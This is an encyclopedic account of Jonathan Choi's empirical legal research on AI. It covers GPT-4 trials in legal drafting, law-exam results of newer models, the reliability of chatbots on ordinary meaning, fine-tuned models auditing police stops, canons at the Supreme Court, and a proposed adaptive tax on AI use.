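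All participants first watched about two hours of training videos on GPT-4. One group then used it for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo, so every task had a comparison group. The professors graded the work without knowing who had used AI. Participants recorded their own time and received a flat $300. They were told to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervising lawyer whose client was concerned about the bill.

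| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | +0.17 | 161 | 122 | -24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | 70 | 48 | -32.1% |
| Employee handbook | +0.07 | 37 | 29 | -21.1% |
| Client memo | -0.07 | 244 | 216 | -11.8% |

The time savings were statistically significant on every task and totaled about 97 minutes out of 512, or 19 percent, across all four. The effects on quality were small. Only the contract improved significantly, by about two thirds of the gap between a B and a B+.

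Choi and his colleagues concluded that GPT-4 improved quality on some tasks and not on others, but the design allows another explanation. If GPT-4 raised every grade by 0.1, and the group using it for the complaint and the contract was also 0.1 better than the other group, those two tasks would show gains of 0.2 and the other two would show none, which is close to the actual result. The groups' nearly identical first-semester averages, 3.35 and 3.34, count against this explanation, but grades from one semester are a rough measure of skill, and the samples were small. The finding on speed is more reliable because both groups worked faster with GPT-4.

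As in the exam study, weaker participants gained most in quality. This time the authors could better check for regression to the mean, because every participant completed two tasks without AI. They compared how well a grade on one unaided task predicted grades on another unaided task and on a task done with GPT-4. For the complaint, a participant who scored one grade point higher on an unaided task would be expected to score 0.66 points higher without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it. The contract showed a similar levelling effect. The handbook and the memo showed none, as one would expect where GPT-4 barely changed the grades. Time savings did not depend much on how fast someone worked unaided.

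Participants were also more satisfied with their work when they had GPT-4, and their ranking of the tasks by how useful it was matched the order of its measured effects on quality. Choi and colleagues took this match as a sign that law firms can trust their lawyers to judge when AI will help. Four tasks are limited evidence for that, especially since each participant had used GPT-4 on only two.

The participants were volunteers from a selective law school, and few had much experience practising law. Their tasks were simpler than many real ones. The memo assignment, for instance, came with the four cases needed to write it. Flat pay gave them a reason to finish quickly, whereas lawyers who bill by the hour have a reason to take longer. Choi and his colleagues acknowledged all this but thought their results almost certainly understated how much time AI could save, because lawyers were getting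 specialised tools and would have more practice than a few hours of training, and the models were improving. This argument is good for the kind of work they tested but weaker for negotiating complex deals or writing high-stakes briefs, which they expected to benefit less.

### Tax questions and LegalBench

Grading essays by hand limits an experiment to a few models and a few dozen answers. In 2023, Choi also joined two larger collaborations that used questions researchers could score in bulk. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys*, with John Nay as lead author, tested successive OpenAI models on questions about the tax code and Treasury regulations, and each new model did better than the last. GPT-4 did best when given the relevant law and some worked examples, but it still fell short of an expert tax lawyer. LegalBench, led by Neel Guha with Choi as one of many co-authors, collected 162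 tasks from lawyers and computer scientists, covering skills such as spotting issues, recalling rules and interpreting contracts. These standard tests make models easy to compare, but short questions with known answers leave out much of what the Minnesota graders looked for in an essay.

### Newer models on law exams

The exam scores from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date. The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025) reported on a similar experiment at the University of Maryland. Professors there graded OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that generates intermediate steps before it answers, on the same curve as their students. It received three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between a B+ and a D.

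The Maryland group repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 and found no clear improvement, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The newer model received two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors suggested that performance might be reaching a plateau but warned that their sample was small. Law school grades are also a poor measure of further progress because no grade is higher than an A+. o3 did worst in administrative law because the Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference after the model's training data stopped.

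*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports the first perfect score by a language model on the US law school admission test. When the researchers removed the reasoning phase, the accuracy of leading models fell by up to 8 percentage points. Asking ChatGPT for a chain of reasoning had not helped in the Minnesota study, which is one of the clearer differences between the two generations of models.

AI models' relative performance on essays and multiple choice may also have changed since the Minnesota tests, where ChatGPT's essays ranked higher than its multiple-choice answers. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four objective law exams in India. But on written papers from the exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court, all five graders gave the human answers a higher total.

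### Later trials and evidence from practice

Schwarcz continued the work on AI assistance with other co-authors and newer tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan each completed six tasks, two without AI and two with each tool.

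This time AI clearly improved quality on four of the six tasks. The gains were in litigation work and did not extend to drafting a contract, the only task GPT-4 had significantly improved in 2023. That reversal is a reason for caution about which task came out best in a small trial. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many invented facts or sources as students without AI, and fewer than those using o1-preview. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports time savings of 12 to 37 percent, close to the range in Choi's trial. Productivity, which reflects both better work and saved time, rose by 50 to 130 percent on five of the tasks.

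A further trial tested whether AI weakens lawyers' own reasoning. Schwarcz, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen ran it with about 100 upper-level Minnesota students in the fall of 2025. Half summarised a set of legal materials with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half did so without AI. Everyone then worked without AI to answer questions and write a memo about a new case. The AI group did better at this stage. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the team had expected it to do worse because it would have engaged less with the materials. The AI group had also written better summaries, and its advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for summary quality. Schwarcz concluded that AI had helped students understand the rules, but he stressed that a three-hour experiment cannot show how years of reliance on AI would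 affect a lawyer's skills.

At the end, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. The best students had also done worse with GPT-4 in the 2023 exam study. Schwarcz suspected that tired students with about 20 minutes left had accepted changes that made their writing less precise. Regression to the mean could again partly explain the result, since no group revised without AI.

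All these trials used students. Results from settings closer to practice are mixed and depend heavily on the task. Salinas (2026) had law professors compare answers from AI tools with answers by fellow instructors. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, won about 75 percent of its comparisons. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to the same tool. Although it had access to a small set of relevant briefs, 66 percent of its answers had problems, such as missing the nuances of a legal context, so it may be unsafe for defenders to rely on them without checking.

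Tools built for a narrow job may do better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an AI assistant for reviewing debt collection cases in which courts may rule without hearing from the debtor. The assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate, whereas Choi's trial found a consistent benefit only in speed.

Longer assignments remain difficult for AI even when no person is slowing the work down. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an October 2026 test of AI agents on legal tasks by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. The leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

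## USC, Washington University and research with language models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Choi turned down a McKnight Land-Grant Professorship, a University of Minnesota award for early-career faculty, and left Minnesota to become a professor at USC's Gould School of Law. There he taught a new course, "AI and the Future of Law". Ridgeway (2023), in *Eye on AI*, reported that his students were curious about how the law would regulate AI, how intellectual property law would apply to new models, and what ethical problems lawyers would face when using them.

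In fall 2025 he taught the course again at Harvard, as the Donald C. Alexander Visiting Professor in Tax Law. He then moved to the James Carr chair at Washington University. His CV dates the chair from 2025, but WashU Law dates it from spring 2026, which is probably when he began teaching in St. Louis, since he spent the fall at Harvard. In 2026 he became faculty director of the law school's AI Collaborative, which trains students, lawyers and judges to use AI. WashU's *Changing the future of law and AI* traces the Collaborative to a one-week course that its co-director, Oliver Roberts, taught in January 2025.

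Choi has also co-founded companies, and he describes two startups on his website: Solomon AI, for tax planning and filing, where he was head of AI from 2023 to 2025, and MPL Risk, for legal compliance. On his January CV, Choi (2026) listed himself as co-founder of MPL Risk in New York since 2025. On his July CV, he gave the company's name as "Midtown Labs", with the same city, role and dates. He does not say on either CV whether they are the same firm. In the opening note of *Prose and Cons*, a paper on police stops, Abrams and Choi thank colleagues and workshop audiences and mention no company.

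### Can a chatbot find ordinary meaning?

By the time Choi moved from word embeddings to testing LLMs as interpreters, judges had begun to consult chatbots. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's landscaping insurance covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. He later did the same for "physically restrained" in a case about a threat with a gun. Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked a chatbot whether a dog would come to harm if it spent more than an hour shut in a car when the temperature outside was 98 degrees. Deahl has since taught a seminar on AI and the judiciary at Washington University with Roberts.

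Newsom reasoned that LLMs can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from dissertations to gossip magazines. In his second opinion, he was more modest and treated them as one aid among several, alongside dictionaries. The law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argued that the models need not be perfect if they are harder to misuse than the existing tools. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that supporters also believe a model might limit a judge's freedom to shop for a convenient dictionary and that it makes interpretive analysis inexpensive.

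Choi tested these hopes in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, due to appear in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2027. He took five scenarios from Hoffman and Arbel's work and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. If a model's answers reflect the meaning of the disputed words, rewording the question should not change them. Choi found that the answers were highly sensitive to phrasing and also varied with the model and with how he processed its output. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so a researcher can either compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" or read the answer the model writes. The two methods can give different results.

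Using a new survey, Choi also found that leading models do not accurately assess ordinary meaning, and he traced part of the problem to post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further, for example to follow instructions. The finding matters for Newsom's argument because, even if the original training text fairly records how people use words, a judge who consults a chatbot is using a model that its developer has since altered for other purposes.

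Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran an independent test with many more scenarios, using 138 insurance disputes on which 1,338 native English speakers had already given their opinions. In one dispute, a driver's satellite navigation system breaks in an accident, and the question is whether it is a car "accessory" under his policy. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine forms. Some forms reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes" or swapped the order of two options, while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. These small changes often reversed the answer. Agreement with the human respondents was moderate at best, and only for some models and some forms.

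Some of the nine forms are awkward. In one, the model must say whether it disagrees that a person is *not* covered, which would confuse many human readers too. But swapping two options should not confuse anyone. The choice of models is the larger limitation. Fourteen of the 15 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other was GPT-4, so the study does not show how well the best current systems would do.

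Research on prompt sensitivity in general poses a different challenge. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Researchers who compare word probabilities, or accept only one exact form of answer, miss correct answers that are worded differently. When Hua and colleagues used an LLM to grade the answers, the variation across prompts fell substantially.

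This could explain some of the instability in the legal studies. Purushothama and colleagues scored their models by the probability of the first word, although they checked this against a manual reading of the written answers and found it more robust. Choi's finding on output processing can also be read in Hua's way, as evidence that the measurement is fragile. But the distinction is of limited help to a judge, because someone still has to choose a method, and better scoring would not fix a mismatch between the models' answers and what people in a survey think.

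The supporters' best evidence comes from Martínez (2025), *Traditional and Computational Canons*. Martínez collected 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text, and asked thousands of people how they read the words. Leading AI models predicted the majority reading about as well as the judges had, but no better. Models can do well on average over 180 cases even if their answer in any one case depends on the wording of the prompt. That may be good enough for a researcher, but a litigant has only one case, and the other side can try many prompts and submit the most favourable answer. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

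### Auditing police stops

Choi's title limits his criticism to off-the-shelf models, which users take as the developer released them. Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular task. In *How to Use Large Language Models for Empirical Legal Research*, Choi (2023) found that GPT-4 classified Supreme Court opinions about as well as human coders, and that fine-tuning did not improve its performance on this simple task. But fine-tuning made a large difference in the study of police stops, which Choi wrote with David Abrams of the University of Pennsylvania.

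Under *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer may stop a person only on a reasonable suspicion of crime that the officer can put into words. A frisk also requires reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous. Abrams and Choi obtained records of 1,010,099 pedestrian stops in a large American city from 2012 to 2023, each with the officer's short account. After a lawsuit, the city had agreed to let a small group of the plaintiffs' lawyers review a random sample. The lawyers found legal grounds for 80.3 percent of the 41,332 stops they judged. For example, they rejected the stop of a man "acting suspiciously" outside a high school but accepted the stop of a man in a group that had been blocking a shop doorway.

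The researchers trained several models on 80 percent of the lawyers' decisions, used another 10 percent to adjust the models, and tested them on the remaining 10 percent. They also gave a law student detailed instruction and several rounds of feedback, then had the student assess stops.

| Method | Accuracy, all stops | Accuracy, most confident half | Share of stops it can classify at 95% accuracy |
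|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 87.9% | 98.2% | 74.6% |
| Random forest (word counts) | 83.6% | 94.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2, off the shelf | 81.5% | 92.5% | 17.0% |
| Law student | 77.0% | 93.5% | 41.9% |

Someone who approved every stop without reading the report would be right about 80 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 barely improved on that, and the law student did worse. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 cut the errors roughly in half. Its confidence scores may matter more in practice, because a city could use the model for the clear cases and send the rest to lawyers. Llama 3.2 was nearly as accurate and is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

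Accuracy here means agreement with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and other lawyers may disagree with them. The city's own attorney reviewed 1,311 of the same stops and agreed with them on 87.0 percent. Abrams and Choi suggest that a model at 90.1 percent may be approaching the limit of possible accuracy, while acknowledging that opposing sides in litigation have reasons to disagree. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the model learned from the plaintiffs' lawyers' decisions and the city's attorney did not. The confidence scores are more persuasive evidence. The two sides agreed only 65.4 percent of the time in the one-eighth of cases where the model was least confident, compared with 95.6 percent where it was most confident, so low confidence does seem to mark cases that are legally hard.

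Abrams and Choi then applied the model to all one million stops. With controls for time, place and officer, stops of Black suspects were 1.0 percentage point more likely to be illegal than stops of white suspects, and stops of Hispanic suspects were 0.3 points more likely to be illegal than stops of non-Hispanic suspects. The gap between non-Hispanic Black men and non-Hispanic white men was 1.6 points.

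Earlier researchers had mostly looked for discrimination by comparing how often searches turn up contraband, which can be misleading. Suppose officers frisk anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of carrying a weapon. In one group, half of those frisked have a 10 percent chance and half a 50 percent chance, so 30 percent of frisks find a weapon. In another group, half have a 10 percent chance and half a 20 percent chance, so only 15 percent do. The officers applied the same threshold to everyone, but the lower rate makes it look as though they frisked the second group on weaker suspicion. Measuring legality directly avoids this problem.

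The racial gaps, however, are small beside an error rate of nearly 10 percent. Errors spread evenly across groups would mostly obscure a real gap, but if the lawyers' decisions or the model's predictions were harsher for stops of one group, they could create a false gap or hide a real one. The lawyers and the model also had to assume the officer's account was true, so a false story with the right details would pass, and a lawful stop would fail if the officer described it carelessly. Software such as Axon's Draft One already writes police reports from body-camera audio, and Abrams and Choi see such reports as possible material for their model. If officers came to rely on these tools, an audit might measure how well the software writes.

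The study also simulated replacing the worst officers with median ones. Replacing the worst tenth would lower the share of illegal stops by 1.1 percentage points, and replacing the worst half would lower it by only 2.5. Illegal stops are evidently too widespread for a department to solve the problem by removing a few officers. An earlier version of the study looked for rules that officers could follow to avoid illegal stops, but found no set of rules that worked as well as the model.

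*Machine Learning and Deterrence*, a working paper by Choi, Daniel Chen, Henrik Sigstad and Ramya Vunikili, gives a theoretical reason for caution about letting predictions decide cases. It argues that an algorithm can reduce both wrongful findings of liability and wrongful acquittals and still weaken the incentive to obey the law, because it may judge people partly by the record of others like them. An employer in an industry with a bad record gains less from treating workers lawfully if the prediction will count against the firm anyway. The authors measure the extent of such discrimination by applying models to more than 200,000 Brazilian labour court cases.

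### Canons at the Supreme Court

In his early work on the Tax Court, Choi could count only the interpretive tools he had listed in advance. LLMs let him search for canons he didn't already know. *Canons and the Court*, which he wrote with Nina Mendelson and which the *Yale Law Journal* will publish in 2027, covers every Supreme Court opinion from 1791 to 2024. The models picked out canons from the raw text and grouped them, and Choi and Mendelson checked the results against human-compiled datasets.

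Choi and Mendelson found that canons go in and out of fashion. In many or most cases, canons supported both sides, and they could find no ranking the Court could use to decide which canon should prevail. The use of canons also had no effect on how likely the justices were to decide a case along ideological lines. These findings give large-scale support to the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's 1950 complaint that for almost any canon a judge might cite, another leads to the opposite result.

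Martínez reached a more favourable conclusion. In each of the 180 disputes he studied, the judge had invoked one canon over another. He asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people to interpret the words, and typically about three quarters of them agreed on a reading. The courts had chosen that reading in four out of five cases. When Martínez paid lawyers for correctly predicting the majority reading, they succeeded at a similar rate. Judges who cite canons therefore seem, for the most part, to be sincerely trying to follow the text.

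The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Readers may agree on which canon fits a particular sentence even though no canon consistently prevails over another. The samples also differ. Martínez chose cases in which a judge called the meaning plain, whereas the Supreme Court tends to take cases on which lower courts have disagreed. Canons could therefore be a fair guide in ordinary litigation but a poor one in the disputes that attract the most attention.

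Choi's results are harder to reconcile with his own tax scholarship. In *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, he wanted courts to apply settled canons so that taxpayers could predict the outcome. Canons may not make outcomes predictable if their popularity changes over time and they have no order of priority. The anti-abuse doctrines may be more stable than canons in general, and his earlier proposal gave them a definite role. The new dataset might help to show whether tax canons are an exception.

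### Lawyers' jobs and a tax on AI

Choi's randomized trial left open whether law firms would use the time that GPT-4 saved to take on more work or to hire fewer juniors. He lists a December 2025 *MIT Technology Review* article, "AI might not be coming for lawyers' jobs anytime soon", among the media appearances on his CV. David Freeman Engstrom of Stanford told Axios in *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that firms may be preparing for "a world in which you need fewer human lawyers", but Tiffany Tucker of the University of Houston thought that AI might create new kinds of legal work.

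Choi's main paper on AI policy, written with Paul Connell of the University of Wisconsin, starts from the same uncertainty about workers in general. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace human labour or make it more valuable. Yet most policies commit the government to one answer. A ban on data centres is based on the assumption that AI does harm, while bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the cost of AI hardware early, is based on the opposite assumption.

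The case for a fixed tax rests on an idea from the economist Arthur Pigou, that people should pay for the harm they impose on others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) provides a simple version. Suppose that automating a task reduces consumer demand by ℓ and that N firms share the loss equally. The firm that automates bears only ℓ/N, so the ideal tax is the remainder:

tax per task = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

If one of ten firms caused a loss of $100, it would bear $10 of the loss itself and pay a tax of $90. But if AI makes workers more productive and raises their wages, there may be no loss to correct, and the $90 tax would discourage something useful.

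Choi and Connell extended a standard macroeconomic model of automation to compare policies in two situations, one where AI replaces workers and one where it complements them. A tax designed for the first situation caused large welfare losses in the second, and the opposite mistake also reduced welfare. They therefore propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this one improved welfare in both situations.

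Under their plan, Congress would first equalise the taxes on capital and labour, so that the tax code no longer influences the choice between a machine and a worker. It would then enact a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent labour-market body would tie the rate, which could be negative, to changes in real wages or to unemployment caused by AI.

With a sales tax, the government would not have to observe how much each firm has automated, as it would with the fixed version. But wages also fall in recessions and rise when workers are scarce, so the body would have to isolate the effect of AI, and a mistake could mean taxing AI during an ordinary recession. Wages may also respond only after firms have made investments that they cannot easily reverse.

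ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) rejects any tax on AI use because it would make productive technology more expensive to adopt. The think tank is open to changing how governments tax capital gains and corporate profits, so it might accept some of the first half of the plan. Choi and Connell could reply that their tax becomes a subsidy if AI turns out to benefit workers, but that reply works only if the body in charge can tell when AI is benefiting them.

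They also argue that people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up should both commit to the rule in advance, since each side expects the evidence to prove it right. This argument works if the two sides disagree about wages. But many people who want to slow AI down are worried about safety, and a rule that follows wages could subsidise AI just as its risks were growing. In the version of the paper that Choi described in January 2026, safety was among the motives for slowing AI, and the argument was that a tax does at least as well as a pause or a quota. The adaptive rule is narrower and deals with how to tax AI when no one knows how it will affect pay.
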